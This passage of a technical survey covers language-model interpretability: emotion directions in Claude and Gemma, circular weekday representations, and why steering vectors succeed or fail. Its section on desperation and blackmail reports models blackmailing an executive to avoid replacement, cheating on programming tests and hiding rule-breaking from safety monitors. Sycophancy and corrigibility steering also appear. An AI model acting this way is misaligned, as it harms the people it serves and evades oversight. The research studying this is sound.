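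Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, used neutral text as the baseline and found no model in which opposite emotions had a negative cosine. The lowest value for happy and sad was 0.32. In Claude, joy and sadness do have a negative cosine. Jeong suggests that small models' emotion representations lie within a narrow cone, but the neutral baseline could also account for some of the difference. Claude's emotion vectors are measured from their own mean, so they add up to zero. This guarantees some negative cosines, so the informative result is which pairs have them.

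The choice of contrast text also affects claims that two concepts are distinct. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes a "pain" direction whose cosine with fear was 0.12 when the researchers used a mix of sentences, some of them frightening, as the contrast, and 0.58 when they used neutral text.

### Projecting out neutral variation

Sofroniew and colleagues found that properties unrelated to emotion could still affect a text's score along the raw vectors. To remove some of these, they generated unemotional dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and applied principal component analysis to the activations. This method finds the direction along which a set of codes varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They kept enough of these components, p₁, p₂ and so on, to account for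 half of the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector v:

v' = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

Since the dialogues contain no emotion, they should differ in other ways, such as subject matter or whether they include computer code. Shen and colleagues used the same operation to remove gender from an ageing direction, but they needed gender labels. Using these dialogues removes the need to list the confounds in advance.

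However, the method can only remove what varies in the neutral text. If desperate stories often involve debt and lost jobs, those topics will largely stay represented in the "desperate" vector, because unemotional dialogues about programming or geography are unlikely to mention them. The projection could also remove some real emotional content that lies along one of the projected-out components.

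The projection had a modest effect. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it reduced fluctuation from token to token, but their main findings also hold for the raw vectors. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the extraction on Google's Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that replication, the projection removed 18% of the variance in the vectors and raised the correlation with human ratings of pleasantness from 0.68 to 0.72.

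### Reading emotions that a text does not name

Sofroniew and colleagues first scored a large collection of unseen documents, including web text and chat transcripts, on each direction, and the highest-scoring passages illustrated the right emotion. The match holds for passages rather than single words. In Gemma, Hollowell found that at least 52% of the directions scored highest on a token with no conceptual content of its own. Even when a document contained the emotion word, the highest score fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

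Next, the researchers multiplied each direction by the table that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every possible next token, to see which words the direction promotes. The "desperate" direction promoted "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", while the "sad" direction promoted "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The stories were not supposed to contain the emotion words, so the directions evidently captured more than the examples' exact wording.

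For a third test, the team wrote 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. One user's dog has died, and another has an eviction notice and no savings. The team scored the activation just before the model's reply, and the messages generally scored high on their intended emotions. All 12 also raised the score for "loving", perhaps because the model was about to give a sympathetic answer.

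These three tests do not rule out a simple explanation based on vocabulary, since stories about grief share many words even if none of them is "grief". Barenholtz applied nearly the same method to averaged word vectors, which ignore word order and context. Another model had written the stories under the same ban, and they covered 12 emotions. On the vector for a given emotion, a random story about that emotion outscored a random story about another one 84–88% of the time. The vectors correctly classified 41–51% of the stories among the 12 emotions, compared with 8% for random guessing.

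Prompts that differ only in a number are harder to explain this way. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose increased to a life-threatening level, the score for "afraid" rose and the score for "calm" fell, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers. In a related prompt, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses at the number itself. In later layers, the larger dose raised the score for "terrified", most sharply just before the reply. The model must therefore have combined the number with the rest of the message.

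The directions appear to track the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood. Across eight prompts, scores during the reply correlated at 0.87 with scores just before it, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character hides an emotion or talks about something else. It chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

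### Changing what the model prefers

To test whether the directions affect choices, the team listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between the activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs and compared its scores for the answers "A" and "B".

They summarised the choices with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the usual scale, an activity rated D points above another should win a share of their comparisons equal to

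1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and defrauding the elderly 583.

The team then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and scored the activations at the words describing that activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" score had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo rating, and the "hostile" score had one of −0.74.

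For the steering test, the researchers split the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector at several middle layers, only on the words describing activities in one half. They used a steering strength of 0.5, which means the added vector was half as long as the average activation at that layer. If the vector is at right angles to an activation of average length, adding it turns the activation by about 27 degrees.

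Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. With these shifts, an activity would win about 77% and 15% of comparisons, respectively, against one that previously had the same score. Both effects are large, but much smaller than the gap of almost 1,900 points between the best and worst activities.

Across 35 emotion directions, the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the original correlation between score and preference. Unlike with the truth directions, the correlation between a direction's score and preference was a good guide to how steering with that direction would change preference. The 35 results are not independent confirmations, because many of the directions differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. Because the vector was added at the words describing the activity, steering may have changed how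 the model interpreted the activity as well as how much it preferred it.

### Pleasantness and intensity

In a principal component analysis of the 171 vectors, the first component runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism and accounts for about a quarter of the variance. The second accounts for about 15% and separates intense emotions, such as outrage and enthusiasm, from quiet ones, such as nostalgia. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence and arousal. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a human study from 1977, the first component correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness, and the second at 0.66 with their ratings of intensity. The remaining components account for more than half of the variance, so the vectors also contain much else that distinguishes particular emotions.

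Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the layout surprising and thought simple word vectors might show something similar. Hollowell tested this by applying the recipe to Gemma's token vectors before the first layer processed them. Pleasantness already had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.72 at the main layer. The correlation for intensity rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so the network's layers contribute much more to intensity.

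The pleasantness dimension replicates well in other models, but intensity is less reliable:

| Study | Model | Story writer | Pleasantness | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| | Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
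| | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Hollowell does not count intensity as replicated, because the result held only in late layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small models each read stories written by both. Gemma's stories gave a clearer intensity dimension in both models, so the examples mattered more than which model read them. The correlations in their rows are the highest at any layer, so comparing them with results from a single layer chosen in advance somewhat favors them. The study also used only nine stories per emotion. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same two dimensions in three more open models, using a different method.

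### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in a fictional office scenario. The model plays an email assistant called Alex and learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognised such tests so readily that it did not blackmail anyone.

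*Gemotions*, an independent project, tried the same experiment on Gemma 4 31B, using directions from 171,000 stories by one of Google's Gemini models. Both experiments used a strength setting of 0.05:

| Change | Blackmail by Claude | Blackmail by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 89% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | not tested |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 82% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 91% |

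In Claude, both directions had large effects. In Gemma, each change moved the rate the same way as in Claude, but with 100 trials per condition, chance could plausibly explain even the gap between 82% and 91%. The project's write-up notes that the high baseline limits the range of possible effects. That limit applies to increases, but it doesn't explain why adding "calm" lowered the rate by only 4 points. The setting may have been too weak for Gemma, or the scenario may work differently in that model.

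As the "angry" direction was added more strongly, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. The decline did not mean that the model was behaving better. At 0.1, it angrily told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone cannot explain the results.

Jeong's experiments on small models also show abrupt effects. When the "calm" direction was added to GPT-2, a model from 2019, raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the probability of anger, as measured by a separate emotion classifier, from 0.95 to 0.04. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, raising the strength from 0.005 to 0.05 increased perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, from 15 to about 1,870, and the text became incoherent. Across all the models, the classifier detected the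 intended emotional shift in 37 of 40 comparisons, so the directions worked at suitable strengths.

### Emotions or situations

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of emotion concepts lead it to express itself and behave like a person under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. They also acknowledge that the directions come from artificial stories and probably still contain confounds from the stories' settings. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support for the comparison with biological emotions. It argues that the directions change the model's output without the wider changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals.

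Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the results also fit a different explanation, in which the model represents features of a situation, such as how few options remain, whether someone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction computed from stories about desperation would partly capture these features. Adding that direction would still change behaviour, but only because it overlaps with the model's representation of the situation.

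The published sample stories make this plausible. In one "desperate" story, a man has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest. In another, a freelancer cannot pay the rent. The Tylenol test does not distinguish between the two readings either, because a larger overdose is both more frightening and more dangerous.

Peiris also cites evidence from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while directions for negative emotions and for perfectionism, a personality trait, made them less common. Peiris suggests that negative emotions and perfectionism both put the model in a context that calls for care.

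In programming tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could pass only by cheating, adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating, sometimes without any sign of desperation in the text. Subtracting the "calm" direction also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. Peiris takes the composed cheating as another argument against the emotional reading. This one seems weaker, since a representation could affect a decision without affecting the tone of the writing. The situational reading is also very flexible, because after seeing a result, one can usually name a situation that fits it.

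Peiris therefore proposes a test that could count against either reading. In some episodes, Mythos Preview broke a rule and hid the evidence. Anthropic analysed these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, and found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. The report gives no emotion scores for those episodes. If the scores were flat while the concealment features were active, this would favour the situational reading, and a safety monitor based on emotion directions would miss this kind of behaviour.

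## Days of the week and the choice between straight and curved paths

Calm and desperation each had a direction in Claude, but no single direction can put the days of the week in order, because Monday comes again after Sunday. The mean difference cannot represent "one day later" either. Subtracting each day's code from the next day's, including Sunday's from Monday's, gives seven differences. Their average is exactly zero, wherever the codes lie, because each code is added once and subtracted once.

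### Seven days on a loop

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) examined how GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. One group placed the seven days on a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the twelve months.

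Each point on a circle has two coordinates. Under their definition, the pair counts as a single feature only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two features that are independent or never occur together. A circle qualifies because each coordinate limits the other. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if the first is 1, the second must be 0. The circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat subspace, though one with two dimensions rather than one. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

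### How text produces the loop

As with word offsets, the explanation starts from how often words occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months are mentioned together depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and March, for example, occur together about as often as June and August.

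Suppose the dot product of two days' codes is 1 for a day with itself and halves with each day of separation, to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In a table of these values, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The components of such a table are waves: a sine and cosine that complete one cycle per week, a pair that completes two, and a pair that completes three. If θ is a day's position in the week, written as an angle, its code (apart from a part that all days share) is

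(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, a₃ cos 3θ, a₃ sin 3θ)

The first pair puts the days on a circle. This pair accounts for 61% of the variation between days in this example, so a plot of the two strongest components shows a neat ring. The faster waves add ripples that bend the ring out of its plane. Sequences that do not wrap around, such as historical years, give an open curve with similar ripples.

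When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia co-occurrence table covering 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle. Other words also carry information about the time of year, because words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often near some months than others. The proofs concern word vectors, but the same shapes appear in large language models, where they also depend on context. The circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

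### What a straight line passes near

If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. Its distances to the seven days range from 0.81 (Tuesday and Wednesday) to 1.22 (Saturday), so it is not close to any day, though it is slightly closer to the days in between.

The ripples can remove even that preference. With the halving dot products, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday has a dot product of (1 + 1/8)/2, or 0.56, with Monday and (1/2 + 1/4)/2, or 0.38, with Tuesday. All the codes have the same length, so the day with the highest dot product is the nearest. Along this line, the nearest day therefore switches directly from Monday to Thursday. The same happens whenever similarity drops steeply at first and then levels off, as the co-occurrence of real months roughly does.

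### Four tasks in Llama 3.1 8B

Wurgaft and colleagues, whose video model blurred a car between two positions, also compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", along with others about months, letters and people's ages. They took the activations at layer 28 of 32, reduced each to 64 numbers, and averaged those for questions with the same answer to get one centroid per answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the centroids in order.

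The two paths from centroid h₀ to centroid h₁ are

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, s(u) is the point at position u on the curve, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two centroids. For each pair of answers, the team inserted 50 points from each path into the model and averaged the resulting probabilities over 16 prompts.

On the curved path, probability moved through neighbouring days in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the middle, unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any single day.

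The curve succeeds partly because it passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, which should make the model answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a more informative test that starts from the outputs. They searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and compared the resulting path with the fitted curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the paths for weekdays scored 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

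To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the team averaged the model's probabilities over ordinary questions with the same answer and fitted a second curve, N, through these averages. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is 0 when they are identical and grows as they overlap less. Between certainty about Monday and an even split between Monday and Thursday, it is 0.35. Between certainty about Monday and an even split over all seven days, it is 0.97. The unnaturalness of a path adds up the distance from each output p(t) to the closest point on N:

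E = ∫₀¹ min D(p(t), q) dt, with the minimum over all q on N

| Task | Curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The line's score was 2.6 to 3 times the curve's on every task. Scores for different tasks are harder to compare. Under the formula, a score of 13.49 would mean a typical overlap of about one part in 700,000, so the published values may be on a different scale.

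The team also tested a two-dimensional concept. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a long random walk through it, from which it learned which words were neighbours. The codes formed a curved sheet. Moving along the sheet changed either the row or the column while keeping the other fixed, whereas straight paths again jumped.

### Replacing a code and adding a vector

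Wurgaft and colleagues call the straight path linear steering. Their method replaces each prompt's code with a point on the line, so every prompt gets the same 64 numbers. Adding the vector t(h₁ − h₀) to every code would instead preserve whatever is specific to each prompt, and the result would lie on the line only if the original code did.

The difference is large for prompts about other days. On the circle, the vector from Monday to Thursday takes Saturday to a point 2.2 from the centre, whose nearest day is Friday. If the vector meant "three days later", it would take Saturday to Tuesday. The scores in the table therefore don't measure how well one fixed vector would work on prompts about different days.

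A vector between two particular days does carry over from one context to another. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, collected web excerpts that ended in a weekday and found that the codes for the same day were widely scattered. When they swapped the final word for each of the other six days, the earlier text shifted all seven codes by about the same amount. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. The step from Monday's code to Thursday's is therefore much the same in different texts, and adding it preserves the context that replacing the code would erase.

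### Whether anything lies between two days

A fitted curve has points between Monday and Tuesday, but the model may not use them. Gupta and colleagues tested this by moving codes along the curve at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output changed little near each day and switched rapidly between days. The same happened with Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions. Smooth output at layer 28 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the points in between, since only a few layers remain to turn a gradual change into a sudden one.

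Time of day fills little of the gaps between days. Clock times shifted the codes in the expected direction, with Monday evening closer to Tuesday, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts about when a train leaves, moving halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. The team then took the mean difference between late and early times, removed the part that ran along the ring, and added a step of the same length in the remaining direction. This changed the prediction by one to two hours.

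Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps either. As the sentences became more evenly balanced between the two days, the codes moved toward the centre along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. The straight line between two days also does not follow these codes. For Monday and Wednesday, its midpoint lies in the direction of Tuesday, which is not one of the two possible days.

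Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that low sensitivity to small changes is not a proven sign of a natural code, and that weekdays are especially likely to behave like separate states because there are only seven. A concept such as colour could behave differently.

### A forecast that spreads out

Numbers give a clearer test because 500 lies between 300 and 700. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama 3.2 model long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The model's representations of means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, formed a curve.

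The team took codes for a mean of 300 and added half the mean difference between the 300 and 700 groups. The predicted mean reached 500, but the spread grew far beyond 100. Following the curve also moved the mean toward 500 but kept the spread close to 100.

Checking only the mean would have missed this fault. A forecast that mixes the two original distributions equally also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Such a forecast would be the numerical counterpart of ghosting. Sarfati and colleagues added a vector to each code instead of replacing it, so replacing codes isn't the only cause of the trouble with straight paths.

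Wide forecasts can occur naturally. When a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's own forecasts widened for a while before settling. The straight edit is faulty because it was supposed to change only the mean, but it also changed the spread.

### How much longer the curve is

The distance along the manifold divided by the straight distance shows how far the two paths diverge. On the circle of seven days, the ratio grows with the separation:

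| Days apart | Straight distance | Distance along the circle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 1.38 |

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, estimated such a ratio for 500 random pairs of codes per concept. The ratio varied between concepts, which included power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. Their steering method computes polynomial combinations of a code's numbers, adds the mean difference in these curved coordinates, and finds an activation that approximately matches the result. It needs only two labelled groups. On artificial data with adjustable curvature, it outperformed the ordinary mean difference most when the curvature was high. It also did better on a range of behaviours in two small language models.

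In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) applied the idea to about 2,000 personas, such as a conflict-averse pediatrician. They linked each persona's code to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest route between two personas through this network. For the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios, they scored how consistent the model's replies were at points along each path:

| Model | Straight line | Route through neighbours | Smoothed route |
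|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain came from staying near the codes of real personas, and smoothing the route added less. For pairs with the lowest ratios, all the methods performed about equally well. Xu and colleagues recommend the curved route when the ratio exceeds 1.2, and they estimate that about 60% of random pairs meet this condition.

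That threshold does not apply to other work. On the circle, both distances are in the same units, so a ratio of 1 means a straight path. Raval and colleagues divide a distance measured in activations by one measured in an autoencoder's shorter codes, so stretching a flat space could also change their ratio. Xu and colleagues rescale directions by how much personas vary along them before measuring the route. Within either study, the ratios can rank pairs, but a value above 1 does not prove that the manifold is curved.

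### When a straight line is enough

Fitting the curve requires a centroid for each of several values and knowledge of their order. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this limit and have not tried the method on more abstract concepts, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. These concepts have no agreed sequence of values, but computing a mean difference requires only examples with and without the behaviour.

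For a concept with two values, such as true and false, the straight and curved paths are the same, because the smoothest curve through two centroids is a straight line. Even with seven values, both paths end at the same centroid. Someone who wants the model to answer "Thursday" can move the representation to that day's centroid in one step, so the path matters only if they use points along the way. Between neighbouring days, the two paths hardly differ in length.

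### A path without ordered labels

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) remove the need for labelled centroids and a known order. They train an encoder so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's output probabilities, then search for the shortest path by that measure. The method still needs a list of the concept's words, such as the seven day names. The team ran it on the same four tasks with the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, and scored unnaturalness in the same way (lower is better):

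| Task | Straight line | Labelled curve | Label-free path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 |

The line and the labelled curve nearly tied on weekdays, which conflicts with Wurgaft and colleagues' result. But the tie is weak evidence about the paths' shapes, because neither path steered the model well in this run. A day name was the most likely next word at only 4–5% of the points along them. The label-free path produced a day name at every point, but it replaced all 4,096 numbers of the activation, while the other two changed only a 64-number part. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven. Running the line and the labelled curve on all 4,096 numbers would show how much of the label-free path's advantage comes from the path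 itself.

The label-free path also lost the order on the longest sequence, ages. It passed through only 14% of the ages between its endpoints, compared with 95% for the labelled curve. A likely reason is the same one that made Laine's shortest paths between pictures fade. If the model is certain of the day at each stop, moving probability directly from Monday to Thursday is only a third as long as moving it through Tuesday and Wednesday.

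## Why some directions change behaviour and others do not

Flattery has no natural order like the days of the week, so people who want a language model to flatter less usually use a single direction, the difference between the model's mean activations on examples with and without flattery. This method works well for some behaviours, but for others it does nothing or backfires. Researchers have computed such directions for hundreds of behaviours and topics, enough to look for what the successful ones have in common.

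### Adding the difference between two answers

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each training pair is one multiple-choice question with two endings, like the earlier choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. They average the difference between the two endings' activations at the answer letter over all pairs to get a vector. While the model writes a reply, they add a multiple of this vector at every token after the user's prompt.

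One of the seven behaviours tested was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In one example, a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model called this "a great idea" when twice the sycophancy vector was added, and warned about sugar and fat when the same amount was subtracted.

On multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered this to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept changes to its goals, subtracting the vector lowered the average probability from 0.57 to 0.45, and adding it raised the probability to 0.83.

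### Effects that reverse

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined the effect of steering on individual questions instead of averages. They used 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured how fast the model's preference for the intended answer rose as they increased the steering vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, this preference fell for almost half of the questions.

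The answer format was part of the cause. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was A, others when it was B, although the training pairs contained both equally often. Suppose that adding a vector raises the preference for the sycophantic answer by 1 and the preference for the letter A by 1.5. The total effect is 2.5 when the sycophantic answer is A and −0.5 when it is B. If the two cases are equally common, the average effect is 1, but the vector lowers the preference for the sycophantic answer on half of the questions. Balancing the training letters cancels their average contribution to the vector, but it doesn't control how later layers respond to the vector.

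Belrose's theorem does not rule out such reversals, because it assumes that the later layers use the concept through one linear score. Adding a fixed vector changes that score by the same amount on every input.

Answer letters and yes-or-no wording explained much of the variation in steering's effect in some datasets and little in others. The effect depended more on the behaviour than on the model, since the datasets' rankings in the two models correlated at 0.77. Vectors often still worked after Tan and colleagues changed the instructions in the prompt, but they tended to transfer better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly on both prompts. This is a problem when the goal is to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

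### Two sets with the same mean difference

Braun looked for the cause in the training activations. The toy example below uses the consistent set from the beginning of this report and a scattered set with the same two centroids.

| | Consistent: with, without | Difference | Scattered: with, without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3,1), (1,1) | (2,0) | (1,5), (4,1) | (−3,4) |
| Pair 2 | (5,2), (2,3) | (3,−1) | (4,−1), (1,3) | (3,−4) |
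| Pair 3 | (4,3), (0,2) | (4,1) | (7,2), (−2,2) | (9,0) |
| Average | (4,2), (1,2) | (3,0) | (4,2), (1,2) | (3,0) |

The mean difference d is (3,0) for both sets. But in the scattered set, adding d moves the first code without the concept from (4,1) to (7,1), farther from its partner at (1,5).

Braun's first predictor is the agreement between the individual differences Δᵢ and their mean:

agreement = (1/n) Σ (Δᵢ · d) / (|Δᵢ| |d|)

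The average cosine similarity is 0.97 for the consistent set (cosines of 1, 0.95 and 0.97) and 0.33 for the scattered set (−0.6, 0.6 and 1).

The second predictor is how well the two groups separate along d:

separation = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(v₊ + v₋))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two groups' positions along d, and v₊ and v₋ are the variances. The averages are 3 apart in both sets. The variances are 2/3 in the consistent set and 6 in the scattered one, so the separation is 3.7 in the consistent set and 1.2 in the scattered one.

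Across Braun's 36 datasets, greater separation, like greater agreement, was associated with larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

Real differences agree much less than those in the consistent toy set. In the most steerable datasets, individual differences were about twice as long as their mean, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a set have the same length, their agreement equals the length of the mean divided by that length. This suggests an agreement of roughly 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

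Agreement also depends on how the codes are paired. If we re-pair the scattered codes so that (7,2) goes with (4,1), (4,−1) with (1,3), and (1,5) with (−2,2), the agreement rises from 0.33 to 0.75. The vector and the separation stay the same, as would any effect on a model.

Making the differences agree more does not necessarily improve steering. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some of which began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Instructions increased the agreement, and for some prompt types ten pairs were enough to give a nearly stable vector, but no prompt type steered clearly better than the others. Agreement probably rose without improving steering because every difference included the effect of the same instruction, whether or not that effect helped with the behaviour. The vectors for one behaviour also pointed in quite different directions, with cosines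 between prompt types from 0.07 to 0.86, so several directions can produce similar average effects.

### The same pattern in newer models

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, an earlier paper on the same experiments, list the single model and the multiple-choice format as limitations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* removes the first of these, with six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

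ratio = |d|² / (total variance with the concept + total variance without it)

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, so unlike Braun's separation, it also includes spread at right angles to d. The ratio is 3.4 for the consistent toy set and 0.5 for the scattered one. In the six models, its correlation with the steering effect ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Agreement correlated almost as strongly with the effect, at 0.63 to 0.82.

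To find out why the ratio works, the researchers generated artificial codes from a known concept direction and many unrelated features. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the true direction, but only weakly with how many unrelated features were active at once. A high ratio therefore probably means that the examples have recovered the right direction, though the evidence from real models is only correlational.

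### Reading a concept through the output layer

A clean direction may still have no effect if later layers do not use it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the model's own output layer to the activations at an earlier layer, and scores a concept by the share of prompts for which the correct next word already ranks first. Computing this score requires no training.

Billa tested 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, on five models. For each family, Billa added the mean difference between the two groups' activations and recorded the largest rise in the probability of the intended answer. The peak score across layers correlated with this rise at 0.86 to 0.91. Prompts about continents, with a peak near 0.7, were easy to steer, whereas most families about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05 and their probabilities hardly rose.

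Many concepts are present in a model well before the output layer can decode them. At layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, a small nonlinear network could recover more than 70% of the answers in each of five broader task families, but the shortcut recovered none. Adding the mean difference at layer 15 had no effect, but at layer 22, adding a "Paris" direction to "Big Ben is located in" made the model continue with "the heart of Paris, France".

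Billa describes concepts in this middle state as nonlinearly encoded, which may be misleading. A trained linear classifier distinguished the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. The concept was therefore linearly readable, but along a direction that the output layer does not use.

The strong correlation also includes easy cases, since a concept with a score of zero almost never responds. Without the families that scored below 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two small models but stayed at 0.84 or above in three others. Steering can also have little effect on a family with a good score when little room for change remains. One gender family scored 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she", which was already about 0.4, by only 0.012.

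Classifier accuracy is a much weaker measure than separation along the mean difference, so Billa's classifier may not contradict the finding that well-separated groups are easier to steer. Braun's codes have 4,096 numbers, and with that many, a flat boundary can split 1,000 codes into almost any two groups. Braun found that fitted classifiers separated the training groups almost completely even in datasets that were hard to steer, where the groups overlapped along d.

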